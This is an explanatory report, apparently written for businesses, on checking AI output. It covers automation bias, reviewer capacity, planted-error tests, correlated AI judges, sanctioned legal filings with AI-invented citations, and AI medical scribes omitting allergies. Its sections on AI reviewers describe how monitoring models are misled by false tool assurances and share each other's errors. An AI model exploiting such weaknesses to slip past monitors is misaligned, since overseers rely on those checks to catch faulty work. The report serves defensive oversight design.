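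One objection to the crowdworker figures is that people paid a couple of pounds for an online task have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this some support. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, and three other studies that did the same found much weaker bias. Professional reviewers therefore probably do better than the crowdworker figures suggest, provided they have time to review properly.

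Records from real use are harder to interpret. Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) reports that the officials agreed with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Reviewers may agree with a tool because it is usually right, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are careless. Here the officials probably didn't know how often the high-risk label was wrong, because the system doesn't show them.

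### What reduces over-reliance

Employers tend to try training, bonuses and explanations first, but the evidence for all three is weak. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it did not remove the problem. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy and found no meaningful effect, perhaps because the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top tenth.

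Higher stakes may not make people more willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which AI advice lowered the share of questions on which they withheld judgement by 33 percentage points, whether or not anything was at stake. Their accuracy fell by 20 points without stakes and by about 13 with them. An approval form should therefore treat "could not verify" as a normal answer that stops the output from being used, and a manager should be suspicious if nobody ever chooses it.

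Explanations help only when checking the answer takes less effort than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. A link to the right page of a contract meets it, but a generated paragraph on why the clause is safe does not, because the reader would have to read the contract to test it.

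Telling people to be more sceptical of AI can make them reject more of its advice, whether correct or not. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in more than two-thirds of those cases. How the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

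The more promising method is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. Half saw an AI assessment first and could confirm or change it, and half judged first. In the last of three cases, the AI contradicted the evidence. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. The paper describes similar results from earlier work. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrate content of meals, people who answered first followed the AI's errors less, though they still followed some. Green and Chen found that predictions about defendants awaiting trial were most accurate when people made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

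This method doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such techniques failed to reduce the bias, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the stricter versions improve decisions but make the tool less pleasant to use, and that too much friction can hurt performance.

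Having a reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer takes as long as doing the task, which removes much of the reason for using AI. A company can save time by asking for a first decision only on the fields that matter. For example, an accounts clerk might type the total and bank details from a supplier's bill before seeing what the software read, and a script could then compare the two. This way, the software's reading can't influence what the clerk types, and nobody has to spot differences by eye.

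*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence that human oversight can work. The researchers had AI agents carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to writing the paper, using four sets of population and health data. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own code for the data. In another 100, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and the final paper. Three experts who did not know which runs were which found a critical failure in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the supervised ones. Invented or wrong references were the main failure in 21 of the uninterrupted runs and 3 of the supervised ones.

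If the researcher refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues did not count that run as a failure. Part of the improvement therefore consists of bad work that someone stopped, which is exactly what a business wants from a check. A further 80 runs separated the two measures:

| | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code for data | 45% failed | 70% failed |

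Each cell has only 20 runs, too few to say which measure matters more, but the two together did better than either alone. All the runs used a single model, and nobody recorded how long the researcher spent on each approval. But the researcher approved the question and the method before anyone could see the results and grow attached to them. A business can likewise approve the method and the data for a forecast before seeing the profit it predicts.

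### The capacity limit

No review method works if people don't have time to use it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

items × minutes per item ≤ reviewer minutes available

Suppose an AI tool produces 400 reports a week and a proper check takes 12 minutes per report. Checking them all properly would take 80 hours. If the reviewers have a combined 30 hours a week after their other work, they can either check 150 reports properly or spend four and a half minutes on each of the 400.

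If a 12-minute check catches 80% of errors and reviewers have time to check only 150 of 400 reports, checking 150 at random catches 30% of errors overall. Spreading the same time over all 400 allows 4.5 minutes per report, which is better only if the shorter check catches more than 30%. It might if the errors are visible on the page, but it will catch almost none if finding them means opening a source that takes six minutes to locate. Companies seldom make this choice deliberately. Reviewers speed up as the queue grows, while the written procedure still describes a full review.

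Naito cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion gives examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Overloaded reviewers in a company will probably also approve too much, since approving is faster than rejecting.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the workload grows by 30% a year, a review team that doubles in size can keep up for 2.6 years. Naito writes mainly about courts, patent offices and journals, which can't control how much people send them, but a company can control how many outputs its own tools produce. When the review queue is full, outputs should wait. If managers can't accept the delay, they can hire more reviewers, shorten the task or use less AI, any of which is better than letting the check lapse unnoticed.

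### Mechanical tests, thresholds and samples

The easiest way to shorten human review is to automate the checks that only require comparing values. In the emissions experiment, people missed nearly a quarter of the numbers that came from the wrong cell. A script with access to the original data would catch all of them, however many tables it checked. It couldn't judge whether a figure met the reporting rules. People caught only 31% of those errors, so reviewers should spend their time on them.

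A check is only as reliable as the record it compares against. A script that compares an invoice with a purchase order will pass a wrong price if someone typed the same wrong price into the order. If an AI tool wrote both documents from one misread email, they will match. Someone should therefore find out who or what writes to the record and how corrections get into it. Tolerances matter too, because a rule that ignores differences below 2% will pass every 1.9% overcharge.

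Thresholds save time by sending reviewers only the items that seem risky. One kind uses a fact about the item, such as whether a payment is over $10,000. This works well as long as the fact doesn't come from the output under review. If the software misreads a $90,000 bill as $9,000, the payment falls below the threshold and no one reviews it.

The other kind uses the model's own confidence and is much less dependable. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. All eight agreed with human coders on about 68% to 70% of questions. Yorke then applied one rule to every version: send any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. The rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version. It was fairly useful in the default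 version, where the answers it didn't select matched the human coding 83.6% of the time, against 69.6% for all answers. In a version where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule selected almost nothing, and the remaining answers were no better than average. The score in that version may have come from a point before the final answer, so the fault may lie partly in how Yorke extracted it. A company could make the same mistake without noticing, and a supplier's update could suddenly change the scores.

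A threshold therefore needs to be paired with checks on a random sample of the items it lets through. Random sampling is good at finding repeated faults but stops few individual errors, since checking 5% of outputs catches at most 5% of the errors. In the invented supplier invoice example, a fault in every output for a month cost $6.7 million. A clerk who checks five random invoices a day would find it on the first day, after losses of about $220,000.

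Random samples also give an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of outputs contained a material error, the chance of drawing 300 at random and finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a check of 300 finds no material errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. When a check finds no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 items without an error.

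Expensive errors can remain even when a sample contains none. In the earlier example, errors in 0.5% of invoices cost $400,000 a year, yet a sample of 300 would have contained no errors 22% of the time. The 1% limit also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If they catch 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%. Checking a small sample thoroughly is usually more useful than checking a large one at normal speed.

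### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

The direct way to measure a check is to put known errors into the queue and count how many it stops. Airport security managers do something similar when they send testers through with fake weapons. For AI output, it could go like this:

1. Take real errors from the company's own corrections, such as credit notes and amended filings, and copy them into ordinary outputs.
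2. Add them to the normal queue a few at a time. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which items are tests.
3. Keep a list of the planted items outside the review system, and block each one before it can take effect.
4. Count the planted errors that reviewers stopped, and separately the correct outputs that they rejected.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. If they caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%. Even the wider interval is enough for many decisions. For example, a manager could use it to rule out an assumption that the check catches 95% of errors.

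The measured catch rate depends on the mix of planted errors as much as on their number. At the catch rates from the emissions experiment, a test with only misspelled numbers would give 82%, and one with only rule violations would give 31%. The company should plant errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur, or report a separate rate for each kind.

Planting too many errors at once makes the check look more effective than it is. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss more of them. If 2% of the 400 weekly reports contain an error, reviewers normally meet eight a week. Adding 50 in one week would raise the share to about 13% and make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding five a week for ten weeks would keep conditions closer to normal.

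Planted errors also show whether a second check is worth having. If two checks each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If both miss the same errors, 30% remain, and the company has paid for a second check that catches nothing new. To find out, the company can run both checks on the same 50 planted errors. Each will miss about 15. If the misses are unrelated, four or five errors should get past both. If 12 do, the second check adds very little.

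### AI models as reviewers

The overlap between checks matters most when the second reviewer is another AI model. Some lawyers have asked a second model whether a draft is right before filing it, but several studies from 2026 suggest that this is often closer to asking the first model again than to consulting a second expert.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models that judge other models' answers go wrong on the same items. Among ten such judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. That sounds low, but it adds up. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a correlated group is worth is

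n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which for ten judges gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger dependence among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different companies. Paying for a better reviewer may therefore bring fewer errors overall but more errors in common.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found still more overlap among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. Together, they provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, and their majority did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. Yorke's eight versions of one model all gave the same answer on 191 questions (about 16% of the total) where the human coders had chosen another topic. Some of those questions fit more than one topic,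 so the model was not necessarily wrong each time, but agreement among its versions was not evidence that it was right.

Buying a different kind of AI tool to check the output may not help, because it may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a specialised model sold for scoring work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors. The paper doesn't establish whether the cause is similar training, a shared tendency to read criteria too literally, or disagreement among the people who set the correct scores.

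These results come mostly from AI judges that could rely only on their training or the text they were given. *JuryProbe* (2026) warns that a panel of models without sources can accept the same false facts together, and proposes sending the panel's riskiest approvals to a step that compares them with evidence. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to ask which documents the reviewing model opens than which company made it.

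But evidence from another tool can mislead a reviewing model, especially when it is reassuring. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models from four vendors to look for security flaws in software, and gave them notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were false. When a note falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes about the same code. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to check the line in question and see that the warning was wrong. One model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances.

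The models could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked that same model to check each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of them. Instructions to be careful were unreliable, as the best one worked on the first set of code but failed on the next. It worked better to add a separate step in which the model tested each claim against the code and then saw which ones had failed. In a test planned in advance, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. In a business process, the notes that most need a separate check are therefore those that report no problem, such as "identity verified" or "matches contract".

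AI reviewers can also reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, using reviews that always contained the evidence needed. Over 4,551 judgements, the models caught about 99% of the planted errors. They also rejected many good recommendations, and did so more often when the recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully the first AI had worked. In the worst case, a model's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. That model was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so its confidence could not be used to spot mistakes. The two Anthropic models did better, at 22% to 37%. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut false rejections by up to 32 percentage points, a simple improvement for any system that gives a reviewer loose extracts.

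False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Chen and colleagues tested equal numbers of good and bad recommendations. When the reviewing models were given no account of the first AI's work, together they rejected 39% of the good ones. If a company used such a reviewer on 1,000 outputs of which 2% were wrong, it would reject about 20 bad outputs and 382 good ones. At 12 minutes each, the same time as a review from scratch, a person would need 80 hours to sort them. The people checking them would soon learn that most rejections are false alarms.

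Naito objects to the whole approach because a fallible verifier must itself be verified. The same is true of human reviewers, and planted errors can measure how well either one catches mistakes. The stronger argument for AI review is that it doesn't get tired, while Sánchez notes that human vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. An AI reviewer that catches 60% of errors in all 400 weekly reports finds twice as many as experts who catch 80% but can read only 150.

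The best large trial of AI in a reviewing role was in breast screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no difference in the rate of false alarms among healthy women, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not test whether fatigue explained the difference, and it involved one system built for one task, with radiologists still making the decisions. A general chatbot that reviews leases has no such record. But the trial shows that a repetitive visual check supported by AI can work better than one done by two trained people without it, even though the mammography experiment showed that wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead radiologists.

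That makes it worth working out where each kind of check belongs. Suppose the 400 weekly reports contain 20 material errors, and experts who catch 80% of the errors in what they read still have time for 150 reports. A mechanical test could find half of the errors. An AI reviewer with access to the sources would then flag 60 of the remaining reports, including 6 of the 10 that still contain an error. All these figures are invented, but the comparison is useful:

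| Arrangement | Errors stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read 150 reports at random | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Mechanical test, then experts read 150 of the rest at random | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Mechanical test, then experts read the 60 that the AI reviewer flags and 90 others at random | 16 of 20 | 78% |

The experts work the same 30 hours each time. The mechanical test produces most of the gain. The AI reviewer adds to it by directing the experts to reports that are more likely to contain errors, even though 54 of its 60 flags are false alarms. The 90 random reports are worth checking, although they contain only about one error a week, because they provide the only regular evidence of errors the AI reviewer misses and would be the first to show a change in its behaviour.

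## Legal filings, contracts and advice

Court filings are the best public record of workplace AI errors, but lawyers also use similar tools for contracts and internal advice, where an error can go unnoticed for years.

### From an invented citation to a lost case

US lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An invented citation typically gets into a filing when someone asks a chatbot for a decision that supports a point and pastes the answer into a draft. A lawyer commits to the citation by signing and filing the draft. The opponent or the judge then looks up the case and can't find it. By that stage the lawyer can only explain and apologise. The judge may strike the filing, fine the lawyer, award costs or, rarely, decide the case against the client.

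In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, a defendant in a New York trademark case, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later, a co-defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of false citations and asked him to withdraw the brief. He didn't, so the other lawyer wrote to the court. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Affable Avenue's lawyer also included a false quotation in his written response to the court and cited another nonexistent case in a further brief.

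The lawyer said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, including one by a dedicated citation checker, and suggested that the reviews had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this and concluded that AI had invented the cases. If the reviews took place, they either missed 14 invented cases or created them, and nobody looked up the cases afterwards. The lawyer said he did not have time to visit a law library with free access to Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of US law.

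On February 5, 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. It could not avoid the judgment by blaming its lawyer, because US courts treat a lawyer's acts as the client's own. In October, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), she ordered Affable's lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors. She had cut the fees by a tenth, largely because Affable's lawyer worked alone and had limited means. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could now sue him for malpractice, but unless he is insured, he may not be able to cover the company's losses from the trademark case.

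The judge chose this penalty because the lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings. Flycatcher is a worst case for a client, and most cases lead to much lighter penalties.

### Errors that survive a quick lookup

An invented case is the easiest citation error to catch, because a search finds either nothing or a different case. A false quotation from a real decision takes more work, because the checker has to open the decision and search for the quoted words. A misstated holding, where the case exists but the court did not decide what the brief claims, is harder still, because the checker has to read the decision and use some legal judgement.

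Courts mostly sanction errors that are easy to prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York case in which the judge fined a lawyer $2,500 but counted only completely made-up citations. He left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had mischaracterised, though he called such citations grossly misleading.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI can find these errors. They planted them in excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, when language models were unlikely to have contributed, and added statements of holdings that older models had written. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US decisions. GPT-5, now an old model, caught the most:

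| Error | What a person must do to find it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| False quotation | Search the decision for the words | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | Read the decision | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | Open the cited page | 52.8% |

GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors without the search tools and 84% with them, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using a different set-up, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged did contain one. Page numbers were difficult partly because many free copies of decisions don't have them.

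Missing support is harder for models to spot than a contradiction. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York decisions and asked whether each decision supported a claim. The models wrongly passed 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of claims that it didn't contain. The rate for the second group ranged from under 4% for the best model to 49% for the worst. Nearly all the models passed some claims that were true as general statements of law but absent from the decision. A lawyer who knows the field well could easily make the same mistake, so a checker should have to copy out the sentence that supports each claim.

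### Four partners and no citation check

In January 2025, a jury ordered the Chicago Housing Authority to pay $24 million to two children with lead poisoning. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a motion that cited an invented case on a central dispute in the trial. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. CHA* (2025) records how the invented case ended up in the motion.

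The drafter, a partner with 11 years' experience, had used ChatGPT without checking the citations. She knew that three other partners would review her work before filing, including an appeals specialist who led the team. The lead trial lawyer, whose signature went on the motion, looked for typos and errors about the trial. He told the judge that neither he nor anyone else expected him to check 58 citations. He also relied on the firm's policy against using AI, but the firm said that five days before the filing it had replaced that ban with a duty to review AI output.

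Each of these assumptions was reasonable by itself. The drafter thought the check came later, and the signer thought it had already happened. Adding a fifth partner would probably not have helped, because three reviews that each catch no invented cases also catch none combined. If opening a case and finding the relevant passage takes six minutes, one person could have checked all 58 in just under six hours.

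The opponents reported the invented case in May. The signer told the judge in July that the problem was a single citation, and the opponents then listed 14 real cases that did not support what the motion said about them. The firm blamed AI only for two invented cases in its filings, so some of the misstated holdings may have been ordinary human errors. The judge considered the failure to disclose the full extent of the problem more serious than the original mistake. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, he ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the signer to pay $10,000. He did not sanction the drafter.

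The same gap can exist between firms. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but the judge sanctioned only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. A lawyer in that position can't check the citations in time, so the firm that wrote the brief should include proof that it checked them.

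### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public count of court decisions involving invented AI content. On October 10, 2026, his database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such content, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a warning rather than a penalty. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

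Vaquill counts 885 of the US entries (59%) as concerning people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) as involving a lawyer. Companies generally have to use a lawyer in US federal court, so the entries involving lawyers are the better guide to a company's own exposure. The entries on self-represented people still matter to a company that gets sued, because its lawyers may have to bill for time spent proving that the cases an opponent cited don't exist.

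Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These are counts of public cases, so they don't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. Of the 587 entries, 158 included a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. The largest payments were six figures. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports a total of $116,315.09 for two lawyers in one case. These sums exclude unpaid hours, lost clients and any harm to the case.

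A company cannot rely on the other side to catch AI errors in its filings, because the other side may be using AI too. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case after finding invented citations in both sides' filings. According to Mondaq's *All Lawyers In Action Removed From The Record For Misuse Of AI*, one of the firms had an AI policy and its own research tool, but had not designed the tool for Mississippi law.

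### How often legal research tools are wrong

Specialist research tools search a collection of legal documents before they answer, which should make invention less likely. The best-known test of them, by Magesh and colleagues in 2024, covered tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors in that test as incorrect or misgrounded answers, which include answers citing real sources that don't support the claim. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) gives the rate as 17% to 33% of responses but describes the errors too narrowly, as fabricated citations.

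Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports a newer test, from July 2025, that put 200 research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78%, against 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The lawyers may have lost marks for shorter answers, but the result is still a reason not to treat an unaided lawyer's memory as the standard of truth. The legal products beat ChatGPT by six points on source quality, where a specialist database should help.

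Vendors could withdraw from the Vals test before publication, and neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, so the scores may overstate how well legal AI tools perform across the market. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 17% to 33% range, because the Vals graders gave partial credit.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that researchers had built from older models and two legal texts. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. Part of the reason is that longer answers contain more claims, any of which may be unsupported. On European data protection law, one system using GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20% of its answers contained at least one. If the errors were spread at random, that share would be about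 24% (1 − 0.985¹⁸).

Newer general models don't always invent fewer citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The later models also cited more cases, and less famous ones. Today's models may do better, but a firm would need to test that on its own work. Vaquill counts some 30 to 40 entries in the database that name a product sold to lawyers, so a rule that covers only ChatGPT would miss those products.

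### A citation check that works

The check belongs between the last edit and the filing. One named person who did not write the draft should do it:

1. Freeze the draft and list every citation and quotation in it.
2. Open each authority in Westlaw, Lexis or the court's own records, and compare the name, court, date and page.
3. Run a script that searches each decision for the exact words quoted, and look at every mismatch by eye.
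4. Read the cited passage and copy the sentence that supports the claim into the list. If there isn't one, mark the claim "not found".
5. Give the completed list to the signer, and let nobody file without it.

A free database is useful for a first pass, but a case it lacks may still be real. In the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, about a tenth of the distinct citations were missing from CourtListener. The script will also raise some false alarms, because lawyers legitimately shorten quotations or use brackets to change a word. It is still worth running because a person can easily miss one substituted word.

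If a citation fails a check, the argument that relies on it may have to be removed too. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the point. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the judge called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them.

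Lawyers need to check the whole document again after every AI revision. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions. A program that compares the two drafts would have shown the lawyer every sentence that changed.

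Asking several models is no substitute for reading the cases, partly because the models share errors. A California lawyer used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to prepare his briefs without reading the cases. According to The Habitat Group's *Leasing Attorney Sanctioned for Using Fabricated Evidence Generated by AI*, 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, and the court fined him $10,000.

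A company that hires outside lawyers can ask for the completed list before approving a filing. It can also look up a few citations itself, which takes minutes and might have saved Affable.

### What court rules require

Most of the duty to check AI output comes from rules older than generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Failla quotes an appeals court's view that lawyers must at a minimum read the authorities they rely on. Illinois has a similar rule, and its supreme court allows lawyers to use AI as long as they take responsibility for accuracy.

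AI-specific requirements vary by court. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes a rule considered by the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that would have made filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. Vaquill reports that the court declined to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification duty on one firm it had sanctioned, and some other courts require lawyers to disclose AI use. Someone therefore has to check the local rule and the judge's orders for every case.

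The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says that managers in law firms must set clear policies on AI, and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. If a filing contains an error, the Ninth Circuit expects lawyers to tell the court and the opponent immediately and to disclose the error's source. Several courts have said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been frank.

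### Contracts and due diligence

The other party to a contract has no duty to find a mistake and may profit from it. Suppose a seller uses an AI tool to draft a supply agreement, and the tool leaves out the limit on the seller's liability. Both companies sign, and the omission has no effect until a delivery fails three years later. If the error came from a faulty template and the seller signs 40 such contracts a month, it will have signed 1,440 by then. The parties may settle the dispute privately, and the contract won't show who or what drafted it. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that using AI for contracts is safe.

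Published tests also go out of date quickly. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an earlier Vals report, from February 2025, that tested four vendors on tasks including extracting information from documents and redlining (marking changes to a contract). Those products are now nearly two years old. A buyer will learn more by testing a product on 50 of its own past contracts with known problems.

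The test should include contracts with important clauses removed. When tested on court decisions, models often accepted claims that nothing in the text supported, so a tool may well report a liability limit that isn't in the contract.

In due diligence before an acquisition, the costly error is usually a false negative, in which the tool passes a contract it should have flagged. Suppose the target company has 800 contracts, and 80 of them let the customer leave if the company changes hands. An AI tool flags 76 of those 80 and clears the other 724 contracts, including the four it missed. Lawyers who review only the flagged contracts cannot find those four. If they also read 100 of the cleared contracts at random, they have about a 45% chance of finding at least one. It would be better to read the largest contracts in full, search all 800 for words such as "control" and "assignment", and then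 sample the rest.

For drafting, the most useful control is a list of approved clauses that a lawyer maintains. A script can compare each contract with the list and report changed wording, missing required clauses, and clauses that aren't on the list. It can also check names, prices and dates against the agreed terms of the deal. A lawyer then reads the differences before anyone signs. The comparison doesn't show whether an approved clause suits the deal, and it can miss a changed definition elsewhere in the contract. The list should therefore include definitions, because a limit of "12 months' Fees" is worth very little if the contract defines "Fees" as the setup charge.

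### In-house advice

Internal advice gets even less scrutiny than a contract because it may never leave the company. Suppose a manager asks whether the firm can deduct a loss from an employee's pay, a lawyer forwards an AI answer without checking it, and payroll applies it to 600 people. The company is committed once it makes the deductions, and the first person to question the advice may be an employee's lawyer a year later.

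An AI tool can give a wrong answer because the question contains a false assumption. Das and colleagues found high rates of unsupported claims when legal experts wrote such questions. Managers often ask them, for example "How much notice must we give under the termination clause?" when the contract has no such clause. The lawyer should establish the facts before using the tool and check its answer against the contract.

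Location is another common source of mistakes. In the Vals test, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. A company with staff in 12 states should not accept one answer for all of them. Each piece of advice should name the place and date it applies to and link to the current statute or decision. Someone other than the author should open that link before the company acts.

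Checking every informal answer this way would cost too much. The legal department can reserve the full check for advice that leads directly to a commitment, such as a dismissal, a product launch or a change to everyone's pay, and mark the rest as unchecked. An unchecked answer then needs the full check before anyone bases a commitment on it.

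## Medical notes, diagnosis and treatment

Clinicians use AI to write up visits, suggest diagnoses and, in Utah, renew prescriptions. An AI error can injure a patient as well as cost money, so a hospital should rank its uses of AI first by the worst harm an error could do, then by average loss. An error in a visit note can also last for years, because people who never heard the original conversation rely on the note.

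### How one missing allergy spreads

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. In an invented example, a woman tells her doctor that amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, once made her throat swell. The scribe leaves this out of the note. The doctor, who is running late, reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and signs it.

The clinic's prescribing software checks for allergies, but it uses a list that staff update from signed notes, so the list stays empty. A month later the doctor refers the woman to a surgeon, and a second AI tool writes the referral letter from her record. Because the list is empty, the tool writes "no known allergies". The surgical team orders a penicillin, and the hospital's software finds no conflict. The note, the list and the letter agree only because the list and the letter both derive from the note.

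Before signing the note, the doctor could have checked it against her memory of the conversation and possibly a recording. The surgeon has neither and can catch the error only by asking the patient.

A wrong dose can spread in the same way. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which the patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The scribe recorded "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose but would look like an ordinary instruction to a later reader.

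### Why omissions are harder to catch than additions

A reviewer can check a statement in a note by looking for the part of the conversation that supports it. Finding an omission requires going through the whole conversation, deciding which facts mattered, and looking for each of them in the note. A doctor who reads only the draft sees nothing in it to prompt that search.

AI reviewers also have difficulty spotting missing content. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarise, AI models compared notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with missing content.

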